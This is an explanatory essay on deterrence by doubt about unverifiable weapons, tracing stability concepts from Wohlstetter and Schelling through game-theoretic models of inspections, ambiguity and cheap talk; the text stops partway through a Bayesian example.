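# Deterrence by Unverifiable Capabilities, and Whether Stable Arms Situations Can Be Verified

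## The question, its terms and the argument in steps

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by giving the attacker reason to expect that it would lose more than it gained. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) gave roughly this as the word's usual sense in military policy. In the simplest case, the attacker knows what weapons the target would use in reply, but an attacker may also hold back because the target might be armed. A military capability is *unverifiable* when a rival lacks the means to confirm or rule out its existence or quality. *Deterrence by doubt* occurs when suspicion of such a capability prevents an attack, whether or not the capability exists.

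Doubt can also make a situation less stable. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, argues that a state that cannot see a rival's advances is more likely to assume the worst about them, and may then adopt a posture in which it would use nuclear weapons more readily. So one question is when doubt prevents attacks and arms races and when it provokes them. Another is whether two armed parties could ever verify that their situation is stable, which is much harder than verifying compliance with a treaty. Inspectors can accurately count missiles against an agreed limit, but whoever strikes first may still win. Early writers on molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology for building products atom by atom, asked whether stability itself could be verified, using terms that nuclear strategists had developed in the 1950s.

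### Where the idea of stability came from

Colby and Gerson (2013), in *Strategic Stability*, trace the idea to two books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie, who edited one, thought no victory would be worth having against an enemy able to retaliate with atomic bombs. William Borden, who wrote the other, expected the next war to open with a surprise attack on the enemy's atomic forces that would leave it nothing to retaliate with. Which of them was right depended on whether those forces could survive an attack, and in the early 1950s many of the American ones could not. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, led a study of bomber bases for the US Air Force. He estimated that if the United States moved its B-47 bombers to overseas bases in preparation for war, an attack with 120 40-kiloton bombs would destroy 75 to 85 percent of them.

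Wohlstetter (1958) concluded in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to its power to deter. To deter an attack, a state must be able to "strike second". Its weapons have to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation, and the state has to be able to afford all this in peacetime. Weapons that would survive a first strike and could retaliate are now called a *second-strike force*. One journalist had claimed that even an enemy with ten thousand missiles would be mad to attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving, even if they were dispersed and in very strong shelters, at about one in a million.

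The word "stable" came from physics. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the idea, recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that a stable equilibrium recovers when disturbed, while an unstable one collapses; "delicate" in Wohlstetter's title meant "unstable". Wohlstetter compared instability to a gun duel in a Western. If each side can destroy the other's retaliatory forces by shooting first, waiting is reckless for both. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side took account of what the other feared, even if both were rational and understood their predicament.

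These ideas reached officials through diplomacy. From November 10 to December 18, 1958, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and some of their allies met in Geneva to discuss measures against surprise attack. The Americans wanted technical talks about inspection, the Soviets wanted steps toward disarmament, and the conference ended without agreement. The preparations mattered more than the conference itself. That August, an American working group described "stability" as freedom from the threat of surprise attack, and held that it depended heavily on protecting one's own retaliatory forces as well as on inspecting the enemy's. *Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems* (McRae, Lowry and Samson, 1958), a secret paper prepared for the talks, called a situation unstable when either side finds it in its national interest to attack by surprise. In December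 1958, Schelling defined the balance as stable when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back, a definition under which two equal arsenals may be unstable.

This changed the purpose of arms control. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, observed that the new thinking was based on deterrence and sought to enhance the ability to retaliate. Under this thinking, it was also in each side's own interest for its enemy to feel secure, since a frightened enemy might shoot.

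Later writers divided stability into *crisis stability*, in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis, and *arms race stability*, in which neither side gains by a sudden build-up. Hersman, Younis and colleagues, in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, define the first in terms of fear that the other side is about to use its weapons, and the second in terms of fear that the other side could gain a meaningful advantage by building more. Chyba defines crisis stability more widely, to include resistance to false alarms and breakdowns of command. Neither kind of stability is good by definition. Ford (2020) notes that strategic stability can also shield a tyrannical regime or leave room for aggression on a smaller scale. He likens it to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing its own move alone.

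### Three kinds of uncertainty

Discussions of ambiguity in deterrence often run together three different things an attacker may not know.

One is whether the target has the weapon at all, or has one that works. Deterrence by doubt depends on this uncertainty.

Another question is whether the target would use a weapon that everybody knows it has. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, starts from the fact that carrying out a threat usually harms the state that made it, which makes threats somewhat implausible. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, listed ways around this: a state can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the other side unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. All of these affect what the other side believes about the state's will, not about whether it has the weapon.

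The last is how the target would respond to a particular act. Costlow (2021), in *Believe It or Not*, defends the American policy of "calculated ambiguity". Under this policy, as of 2021, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. Adversaries know that the United States has nuclear weapons, but the policy leaves open exactly which acts would count. As Costlow puts it, an adversary therefore has to gamble twice, first that the American response will not be nuclear and then that its attack will succeed against a conventional one.

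The distinction matters because evidence about one kind of uncertainty does not carry over to another. A satellite photograph may settle whether a missile exists without showing whether its owner would use it. The uncertainties still combine. If an attacker sees a 10% chance that the target is armed, and a 50% chance that an armed target would retaliate, it faces a 5% chance of retaliation.

### The deterrence threshold

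How much doubt is enough? Suppose an attacker gains G if the target is unarmed and loses L if it is armed, and gets 0 by holding back. "Armed" here has to mean armed with something that would survive the attack and that the target would use; ten bombers with a one-in-a-million chance of survival hardly count. Let q be the probability, in the attacker's own estimate, that the target is armed. An attack then yields on average

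(1 − q)G − qL,

which is positive only if

q < G/(G + L).

The fraction on the right is the *deterrence threshold*, the lowest probability that the target is armed at which the attacker no longer expects to gain. With G = 10 and L = 990 it is 10/1,000, so a 1% chance that the target is armed is enough to deter. At q = 0.5% the attack still gains 5 on average, and at q = 2% it loses 10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold rises to 10%, and if they are equal it is 50%. A slight suspicion can therefore deter when the suspected weapon is catastrophic and the gain from attacking is modest, but it will do little to protect a state suspected of hiding a few extra tanks.

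Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, had already worked out a similar threshold, which he called the "critical risk". His threshold applies to the chance that a state will be struck first if it waits, and it has the opposite effect, because above it the state prefers to attack. The critical risk equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first. If peace is worth 0, striking first −300 and being struck first −1,000, a state prefers to attack once it thinks the chance of being struck first exceeds 30%. If its enemy's forces are so exposed that striking first is worth −50, the threshold drops to 5%, and an ambiguous radar warning might be enough to make the state prefer to attack.

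The simple formula for deterrence by doubt assumes an attacker that calculates. Wohlstetter described deterrence in general as "aimed at a rational enemy". Ellsberg listed several ways in which deterrence might fail even when the calculation predicts success: the defender may have misjudged the attacker's values, those values may shift at a critical moment, or somebody may act on impulse or without authority. People also treat vague probabilities differently from precise ones. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) reported that in highly ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. An attacker like that would hold back at less than 1% if the worst outcome it has in mind is retaliation. If the worst outcome it has in mind is being attacked while it waits, the same caution could push it to strike.

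The formula also treats the loss as known. But an attacker facing an unverifiable capability may have little idea what the weapon would do. The defender has to guess how the attacker would value the damage, so it cannot work out how much doubt it needs to protect itself. McRae and colleagues believed that the Soviet leadership put a lower value on lives than the West did and a higher one on industry, and they conceded that the "critical" level of damage in their model should be a broad band instead of a line.

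The assumption that probably matters most is that waiting costs nothing. Suppose that an armed rival, left alone, would itself attack with probability s, and that being struck costs the same L as attacking an armed target. Waiting now yields −qsL instead of 0, and the threshold becomes

G/(G + (1 − s)L).

With the earlier numbers, a 50% chance that an armed rival will attack raises the threshold from 1% to about 2%, and a 90% chance raises it to about 9%. If the attacker is certain that an armed rival would strike, attacking pays at any q below 100%, so doubt no longer deters. A suspected weapon that restrains an attacker in a calm year can therefore fail to do so in a crisis, when the rival seems more likely to strike.

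Ellsberg's example shows how a defender can cause this by accident. Unprotected American missiles in Europe would add almost nothing to America's ability to retaliate, because Soviet missiles could destroy them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike more effective, which would give Soviet planners a stronger reason to strike first.

### The argument as premises

*Surveillance* is any means of finding out what arms a rival has, where they are and what the rival is building, with or without its consent. *Concealment*, or counter-surveillance, is the use of hiding, movement, decoys, jamming and deception to defeat surveillance. *Verification* is judging from collected evidence whether a party's statement about its arms is true or whether the party is complying with a limit.

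1. Doubt about a rival's capability makes attacking it less attractive.
2. Such doubt lasts only where concealment holds.
3. Verified stability requires surveillance to beat concealment.
4. Neither side can be sure who is winning that contest.
5. So verifiably stable situations may be unattainable.

The threshold formula supports premise 1 under the assumptions just given. Wohlstetter objected to a looser version of the premise, held by some military commentators of his time, who were confident in deterrence simply because a nuclear war would be full of uncertainties. He answered that American uncertainty about the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter the Soviet Union, which knew both and could choose when to attack. He cited a British air chief marshal who had found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan" on December 3, 1941, four days before Pearl Harbor. Premise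 1 therefore holds only for the attacker's doubt about the target.

Premise 2 is close to a truism, but some weapons are much easier to conceal than others. Chyba notes that a credible missile defense needs tests that rivals can watch, while cyber weapons and a government's advances in artificial intelligence may stay unknown until somebody uses them, and perhaps even afterward. Concealment can also be too complete, since a weapon can't deter rivals who don't suspect it exists. In 1956 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought it unlikely that the United States had found a way to make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. According to Wohlstetter, it had, and Blackett's calculations were wrong because he didn't know. Deterrence by doubt therefore requires that rivals suspect a capability but can't confirm it.

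Premise 3 is probably too strong as worded, because how much surveillance has to find depends on how much a hidden weapon would matter. Wohlstetter pointed out that if two states agreed to keep only small and vulnerable forces, a cheater could gain an overwhelming advantage by concealing a few weapons, but would have to hide a great many if the forces were large and well protected. Surveillance is therefore good enough if whatever it misses could not change the outcome of a first strike. But finding the weapons is not all that is needed. Wohlstetter doubted that any camera at 40,000 feet could disclose an intention. McRae and colleagues repeated an earlier study group's finding that inspection by itself had little value in preventing surprise attack, and warned that the data might expose weaknesses and make matters worse. They also concluded that stability would decay as missiles improved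 unless shelters and defenses improved too, so even a correct finding of stability would hold only for a limited time.

The case for premise 4 rests on the secrecy of surveillance. Hersman and colleagues observe that some sensors give a large advantage only while they stay secret. A state that has learned to track its rival's hidden missiles therefore has good reason to say nothing, and the rival goes on believing that they are hidden. The searching state faces uncertainty too, because it would expect to find nothing whether its rival had no weapons or had hidden them very well.

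The conclusion in step 5 concerns what the parties can know. Two states might be in a stable situation without either being able to establish it. Such stability has some value, but less than it might seem, because crisis stability depends partly on belief. A state that is safe may still strike if it cannot tell that it is.

Premises 2 and 3 describe the consequences of opposite outcomes, so they do not contradict each other. If concealment succeeds, doubt survives and may deter, but nobody can verify that the situation is stable. If surveillance succeeds, verification becomes possible, but any state protected only by a false suspicion that it has a weapon loses that protection. A state cannot have both deterrent doubt and verification about the same fact, but it may have them about different facts, such as a weapon's existence and its location. The United States made no secret of its Polaris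 missile submarines in the 1960s, for example, but strategists believed that no enemy could find them at sea. The argument therefore applies most strongly to weapons whose existence is in doubt, and much less to weapons whose location alone is hidden.

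## How doubt about weapons can deter an attack

The target chooses whether to arm and whether to let inspectors in, anticipating the attacker's reaction, but the threshold formula takes the chance that the target is armed as given. Economists and political scientists have modeled these choices since the early 1990s. Doubt can prevent an attack in all of their models, but how often it does varies, largely because the attackers in them are assumed to want different things.

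### Why silence may reveal weakness

Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, considers two countries with fixed arsenals, each of which knows its own stock of weapons but not the other's. An attack succeeds if the attacker has more weapons, and a failed attack has bad consequences for the attacker. Ignorance can then prevent an attack, because a country that knew its rival was weaker would attack, while one that doesn't know may decide not to risk it. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, interpret the model to mean that doubt protects weak countries, and that strong countries lose a chance to take advantage of them.

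But suppose that a country can prove how many missiles it has. Say it has 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and can show them without expense. A country with 100 will show them, since this discourages attack. Rivals will then assume that any country that stays silent has at most 75, so a country with 75 will look weaker than it is unless it shows them too. The same reasoning applies at 50 and at 25. In the end only a country with no missiles stays silent, so rivals can infer that it has none. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Sobel concludes that it leads to full disclosure, after which somebody attacks under almost all circumstances. Both countries would have been better off, on average, if neither had been able to prove anything, but a country that knows it is strong gains by offering proof.

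Deterrence by doubt would be nearly impossible if unraveling always happened, because refusing inspectors would amount to admitting weakness. But unraveling happens only if proof of strength is easy to provide, is impossible to fake, and makes an attack less likely. The last condition fails if some potential attackers fear a strong target more than they are tempted by a weak one.

### A small power that can arm in secret

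Baliga and Sjöström built their model around that exception. They also let the weak country decide whether to arm, which Sobel's model does not. A big power, known to have advanced weapons, faces a small power that has none at the start. They then act in this order:

1. The big power learns how much it would gain from an attack, and the small power learns whether it is "normal" or "crazy". Neither can see what the other has learned.
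2. The big power may send a message.
3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. The big power can't see this decision.
4. The small power learns whether the program worked and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost little.
5. The big power attacks or holds back.

A "crazy" small power is a rational one that might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists, so leaving it armed is much worse for the big power than leaving a normal one armed. It also values the weapons more in peacetime than a normal small power does. Inspectors can establish whether a small power has weapons, but not whether it is crazy or normal.

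The big power may be a dove, an opportunist or a hawk, depending on its gain from attacking. Doves wouldn't attack even an unarmed country, while hawks would attack even an armed one. Opportunists would attack the small power if they knew it was unarmed, but not if they knew it was armed, unless they also thought it was crazy.

Baliga and Sjöström keep their model general, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be any value from −2 to 4. Attacking an armed country reduces that gain by 4. If the big power leaves an armed country alone, it loses 10 if that country is crazy and 1 if it is normal. There is a 10% chance that the country is crazy. The weapons program costs 4 and works 80% of the time. The small power loses 12 if it is attacked while unarmed, but only 2 if it is armed, because weapons give it back 10.

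If the big power leaves an armed small power alone, it loses 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average. If it attacks, it receives its gain minus 4. It therefore attacks a country it knows to be armed only if its gain exceeds 2.1. With this threshold, the big power is a dove with probability 33%, an opportunist with probability 35% and a hawk with probability 32%.

### What happens with and without inspections

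One possible outcome, or equilibrium, is *full disclosure*. The small power admits inspectors whenever it has weapons, so a refusal shows that it has none. An unarmed small power then faces attack from opportunists and hawks, a 67% chance, and an armed one faces attack only from hawks, a 32% chance. A normal small power that doesn't invest loses 0.67 × 12 = 8 on average. If it invests, its average loss is about 6.1, including the cost of the program, so it always invests. The program works 80% of the time, and the overall chance of attack is

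0.8 × 0.317 + 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.387.

Another equilibrium is *full ambiguity*, in which the small power never admits inspectors. The big power then has to act on suspicion, which needs some basis in fact. Benson and Wen (2012) describe the puzzle in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*. If doubt alone kept attackers away, nobody would pay for weapons, and the doubt would then disappear. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, a normal small power arms some of the time. Governments don't have to choose at random for this to happen, because the same pattern appears if the cost of a program varies from country to country and only the small power knows its own.

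How often a normal small power arms follows from two conditions. The program costs 4 and gives an 80% chance of weapons that are worth 10 in an attack, so it breaks even when the chance of attack is 4/(0.8 × 10) = 50%. If attack were more likely, every normal small power would arm, and if it were less likely, none would. So the chance of attack has to be exactly 50%. With gains spread evenly from −2 to 4, the big power therefore attacks if its gain is above 1.

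The other condition is that a big power with a gain of exactly 1 must be indifferent between attacking and holding back. Let x be the probability that a normal small power invests. The chance of facing an armed crazy country is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance of facing an armed normal one is 0.8 × 0.9x = 0.72x. Setting the value of attacking equal to the value of holding back gives

1 − 4(0.08 + 0.72x) = −10(0.08) − 0.72x,

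so x is about 0.685. A crazy small power always invests, so the overall chance that the small power is armed is 0.08 + 0.72 × 0.685, or about 57%.

In this case, doubt reduces the chance of arming from 80% to 57% but raises the chance of attack from 39% to 50%. Baliga and Sjöström's argument against the conventional view of inspections is mainly about arming. Inspections give the small power a reason to arm, because it knows the big power can't commit itself to leaving an unarmed country alone. Without inspections, the big power can't single out unarmed countries to attack.

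In full ambiguity, a small power with weapons keeps them hidden because showing them would invite an attack. Nobody expects a display, so the big power has to work out what kind of government would make one. A normal government that prevents an attack avoids a loss of 2. A crazy one avoids the same loss and also keeps weapons it values, so it has more reason to try to scare attackers off. The big power therefore takes the display as a sign of a crazy government. In the example, leaving such a government armed means a loss of 10 for the big power, so even the most reluctant dove would attack. Showing the weapons would raise the chance of attack from 50% to 100%. This stops the unraveling and explains how armed and unarmed states could both refuse to reveal whether they have weapons, as Israel and Iraq seem to have done.

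A weakness of this explanation is that the model permits both full disclosure and full ambiguity for the same payoffs. Under full disclosure, the big power treats proof of weapons as normal behavior, while under full ambiguity it treats such proof as a sign of madness. Each expectation sustains itself, and the model does not determine which will prevail. A state that hopes to rely on doubt therefore depends on how its rivals would interpret proof of weapons, even though no state may ever have offered it.

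The example also shows that both governments can prefer ambiguity even though it leads to more attacks. The big power expects to do better under ambiguity whatever its gain from attacking, although the advantage is tiny for an opportunist with a gain of 1, which loses 1.29 on average instead of 1.32 under disclosure. A normal small power expects to lose 6.0 under ambiguity and 6.1 under disclosure, because what it saves on weapons outweighs the harm from the extra attacks. Only a crazy small power may prefer disclosure, if it values keeping its weapons enough. These comparisons count only the two governments' interests, and anybody who cares mainly about preventing war would choose disclosure here.

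### When doubt reduces both arming and war

The rise in attacks isn't a general result. It follows from the assumption that the big power's possible gains are evenly spread. Write F(a) for the probability that its gain is below a. Under disclosure, the chance of attack is

0.8[1 − F(2.1)] + 0.2[1 − F(0)].

When gains are evenly spread, F is a straight line between 0 and 2.1, so this average equals 1 − F(0.8 × 2.1), or 1 − F(1.68), which is 0.387. This is also the chance of attack if a normal small power always invested and never admitted inspectors, because the big power would then attack whenever its gain was above 1.68. Doubt persuades some small powers not to invest only if their break-even chance of attack is higher than 38.7%, and the actual chance of attack then rises to the break-even level. With an even spread of gains, slower arming therefore always comes with more attacks.

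The result can change when most potential attackers are only weakly tempted. Suppose the chance of a dove is 20%, the chance of a gain between 0 and 1 is 70%, and the chance of a gain between 1 and 4 is only 10%, with gains spread evenly within each band. Suppose also that the program costs 0.8 instead of 4, which lowers the break-even chance of attack to 10%. The big power still attacks if its gain is above 1, so the chance that the small power is armed is still 57% under ambiguity. But now only 10% of possible big powers have a gain that large. Changing the spread of gains and the program's cost separately gives four cases:

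| Big power's possible gains | Program cost | Chance of arming, disclosure | Chance of arming, ambiguity | Chance of attack, disclosure | Chance of attack, ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 4 | 80% | 57% | 39% | 50% |
| Evenly spread | 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 39% | 39% |
| Mostly small | 4 | 80% | 38% | 21% | 50% |
| Mostly small | 0.8 | 80% | 57% | 21% | 10% |

In the last case, doubt reduces both arming and war, and every kind of government on either side prefers it to disclosure. Big powers with little to gain from war attack whenever disclosure reveals that the small power's weapons program has failed. If they are unsure whether it is armed, they don't attack, because the small gain isn't worth a 57% chance of facing an armed enemy.

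In the third case, weak temptation to attack doesn't help deterrence if weapons are expensive, because rivals know that an expensive program is probably a bluff. The small power arms only 38% of the time, and many weakly tempted big powers attack anyway. A cheap program makes the suspicion more credible, though it also makes arming more attractive. This suggests that deterrence by doubt works best for a state that could easily have armed and whose enemies have little to gain from attacking it.

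Baliga and Sjöström also find that the benefit of ambiguity depends on what weapons cost. If weapons are very expensive, the small power won't build them even when everybody can see that it has none, so inspections do no harm. If they are very cheap, it will probably build them anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether the program worked. Ambiguity benefits every type of big power only when the cost is between these extremes. With evenly spread gains, that range runs from a program cost of about 3.9 to 4.8. It is fairly narrow, and a real government would have trouble knowing whether the cost fell within it.

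### Who asks for inspections

In the third equilibrium, which Baliga and Sjöström call *mixed inspections*, the big power first sends a tough or a conciliatory message. After a tough message, the small power always invests, and it admits inspectors if it has weapons to show. After a conciliatory message, it admits no inspectors, and a normal small power invests less often.

Opportunists with middling gains from an attack send the tough message, a demand for inspections, because only their decision to attack depends on what the inspectors find. Doves won't attack and hawks will, whatever the inspectors find, so both want the small power to stay unarmed and send the conciliatory message. A demand for inspections is therefore a sign of an opportunist, but a conciliatory message may come from either a dove or a hawk.

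This arrangement fails if hawks are too common compared with doves, because the small power then stops trusting friendly messages. It also fails if every type of big power prefers ambiguity, because none would demand inspections. In the example with evenly spread gains, it could exist only if the program cost between about 3.90 and 3.93. Baliga and Sjöström think an excess of hawks is less of a problem with nuclear weapons, since few governments would attack a nuclear-armed state. Still, whenever the arrangement exists, demanding inspections makes arming more likely.

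### Greedy attackers and fearful ones

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) uses a simpler model to show that the results so far depend heavily on what the attacker wants. In this model, the big power can see how much the small power invests but not whether the program works. A greedy big power, which wants the small power's natural resources, attacks if the chance that the small power is armed is too low, while a fearful one, which worries that the small power's weapons will reach terrorists, attacks if that chance is too high.

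If the small power knows it faces a greedy rival, it will show any weapons it has, so silence will mean it has none. If it knows its rival is fearful, it will prove it has no weapons when that is true, so silence will mean it has some. Doubt survives only if the small power can't tell which kind of rival it faces or faces several rivals of different kinds.

Suppose a 30% chance that a small power has weapons is enough to deter a greedy big power, and a fearful big power attacks only when the chance exceeds 60%. A small power with a 30% chance of being armed is then safe from both, as long as nobody finds out whether its weapons program worked. If inspectors found weapons, the fearful power would attack, and if they found none, the greedy one would. If the thresholds were reversed, so that deterring the greedy power took a 60% chance and the fearful one attacked above 30%, any chance high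 enough to deter the greedy power would provoke the fearful one.

Benson and Wen assume that the attacker acts out of fear, and their results are much more favorable to inspections. They compare a game in which the big power can see whether the small power has armed with one in which it can't. Arming always succeeds, and the big power can offer to pay the small power to disarm instead of attacking it. A "motivated" small power values nuclear weapons for their own sake, and its weapons worry the big power. A "normal" one gets nothing from having them unless there is a war. The big power gains nothing by attacking an unarmed country, so an inspection that finds no weapons makes the small power safe, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model the same finding would lead opportunists to attack.

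Inspections let such a big power threaten to attack only if the small power arms. In the cases that worry the big power most, inspections prevent both arming and war if fighting with the weapons wouldn't repay the cost of building them. Without inspections, both kinds of small power arm and the big power attacks. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) had already called this a "nuclear security dilemma", in which the small power arms because it expects an attack, and the big power attacks because it expects the small power to be armed.

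In their later paper, Benson and Wen found one set of conditions under which doubt deters an attack. Suppose there is an even chance that the small power is motivated. The big power loses 0.6 if it attacks an armed small power, 0.1 if it attacks an unarmed one, and 0.65 if it leaves a motivated small power armed. Buying the weapons would cost more than 0.6. Suppose also that only motivated countries arm. Without inspections, the big power doesn't know whether the small power is armed, so it waits, because it would lose 0.35 on average by attacking and 0.325 by waiting. With inspections, it could identify an armed country and would attack it, because it would lose 0.6 by attacking and 0.65 by leaving it alone.

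Benson and Wen call these conditions restrictive. The big power's worry has to fall within a certain range, here 0.6 to 0.7. The small power has to value owning the weapons more than using them in a war, and using them has to be worth more than the combined cost of building them and fighting. This last condition is strange because it means an armed country comes out ahead when attacked. Benson and Wen suggest India before its 1998 nuclear test as a possible example. It had two nuclear-armed neighbors, wanted the status of a nuclear power and could build weapons cheaply from material it already had, while the United States was only moderately worried.

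Their broader conclusion, that inspections are better in most circumstances, rests partly on a count of regions in a diagram of possible costs and fears, where ambiguity reduces war in only one of six. But the count doesn't show how many real conflicts fall into each region, and the regions' sizes vary. In the example, if the chance of a motivated small power were 10% instead of 50%, the range of worry in which doubt deters would stretch from 0.6 to 1.5.

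Benson and Wen also point out that 190 countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, while only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea remained outside. This is weaker evidence against Baliga and Sjöström than it seems, because in their model inspections are also the better choice for any country that finds weapons too expensive to be worth building. Most of the treaty's members are probably in that position.

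### Imperfect inspectors, mutual threats and time

Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspectors never make mistakes. If inspectors can miss weapons, an unarmed state can't fully prove its innocence even when it cooperates. A refusal is also harder to interpret if a country could lose something by allowing inspections. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) assume that only the weaker country knows whether its loss from opening its facilities would be large or small. A country with no bomb may then refuse because it would lose too much by admitting outsiders.

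Without inspections, the stronger country has to rely on its own intelligence, which may be wrong. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, model a strong country that wants to destroy its opponent's bomb, if there is one. One kind of opponent, the "Provocateur", would welcome an attack when it has no bomb, because an unjustified attack would win it support. In a numerical example where the strong country knows it faces a Provocateur and its intelligence is 90% accurate, there is a 9% chance that it attacks a country with no bomb. The chance rises to about 14% at 80% accuracy and 20% at 75%.

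The opponent's behavior changes much more sharply. The equations imply that the Provocateur builds a bomb about 7% of the time when intelligence is 90% accurate and about 73% of the time when it is 80% accurate. The strong country knows this, so at 80% accuracy it attacks after every report of a bomb and after more than a third of the reports that there is none. The jump comes at about 89% accuracy. Below that, the Provocateur builds somewhat less often as intelligence gets worse, falling to 67% of the time at 75% accuracy, but still far more often than when intelligence is very good. Jelnov and colleagues contrast this effect of unreliable intelligence with Baliga and Sjöström's finding that ambiguity makes building less likely, and they attribute the difference to the attacker's motive. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the strong country attacks to destroy weapons, while in Baliga and Sjöström's,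 an opportunist attacks a country that lacks them.

Deliberate concealment can backfire for the same reason. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a weak country that can jam its rival's intelligence while building a bomb. Better jamming makes the rival more aggressive, which leaves the weak country worse off and more likely to open its facilities. The weak country would do best to make a credible promise never to jam. This result assumes the rival knows how good the jamming is, so it may not apply to a method the rival has never heard of.

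The models with a big and a small power also assume that the small power can't strike first, so the big power doesn't have to fear being attacked if it waits. When both sides arm, doubt can be more dangerous. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) studied models in which two states invest in military strength and then bargain in a crisis. Each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

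Doubt about intentions adds to the danger through the kind of reciprocal fear that Schelling described in 1958. Another model in *The Hobbesian Trap* has two countries choose at the same moment between an aggressive act, such as an arms build-up, and a peaceful one. Suppose each country loses between 0 and 10 points by acting aggressively, with every value equally likely, and only that country knows its own figure. Acting aggressively against a peaceful rival also gains it 1 point, and staying peaceful against an aggressive rival loses it 8. Only 10% of countries would choose aggression if they were sure of a peaceful rival. But other countries have to guard against that 10%, and still others have to guard against them, until 33% choose aggression. If staying peaceful against an aggressive rival loses a country 9.5 points instead of 8, 67% choose aggression, and if it loses more than 10,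 every country does. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that uncertainty promotes peace when toughness makes the other side back down, and promotes conflict when toughness makes it respond in kind.

Time is the hardest feature to add to the 2008 model, in which the small power decides once whether to arm and the big power decides once whether to attack. But a country whose program fails can try again. If it had a 57% chance of arming each year and kept whatever it built, the chance that it was armed would be 82% after two years and 92% after three. Its rivals would soon treat it as armed, and doubt would only have delayed its arming. If the country stopped trying and its rivals found out, the suspicion that protected it would fade.

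Baliga and Sjöström note that a state may be open to attack when it has completed some of the steps toward a weapon, and much safer once it has completed them all. This gives its rivals a reason to attack before it finishes, and Debs and Monteiro (2014) find in *Known Unknowns* that rivals may do so without conclusive evidence that a program exists. Rivals who suspect that a state is still building a weapon may therefore attack, even though they might be deterred if they suspected it already had one.

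## What a claim adds when nobody can check it

A state that refuses inspectors can still influence what its rivals believe about its weapons by staying silent, hinting, making an outright claim or demonstrating a weapon. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the drawbacks of silence and unproven claims with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. Because the machine is secret, it deters nobody. When the Soviet ambassador reveals it, an American general calls it a trick. A demonstration would be more convincing, but with many real weapons it would also show the enemy how to defeat them.

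A hint reveals less than a demonstration and is easier to deny than a claim, but a state without the weapon can hint too. Appearances can work as hints. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas in plain view on the upper decks, while American ships kept missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, although the American technology was far better.

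### Why a free claim carries little information

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, models a state, A, that decides how much disputed territory to seize from another, B, which then gives in or fights. A doesn't know how strong B is, or how much B would mind a war. Suppose B can first announce anything it likes without sacrificing anything, and that one particular announcement would persuade A to seize less. B would then make that announcement whether B was weak or strong, so A would learn nothing from it. Setting aside cases in which A chooses at random between amounts to seize, Fearon shows that A seizes the same amount whatever B announces, and that the risk of war is the same as if B couldn't communicate. Economists call messages that require no sacrifice and can't be verified *cheap talk*.

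Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain why rational states fight, because they could share what they know and settle. For ignorance to lead to war, they must also have a reason to mislead each other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it because revealing it would leave the state vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

Japan faced this difficulty in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had too. But the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less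 likely.

### How far a claim changes belief

Fearon's result describes the extreme case in which everybody would make the same claim. In practice some armed states prefer secrecy, and some unarmed ones are afraid to bluff. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has a certain weapon. Suppose also that 90% of states with the weapon would claim to have it, and so would 60% of states without it. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the rival's belief after a claim is

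(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.073.

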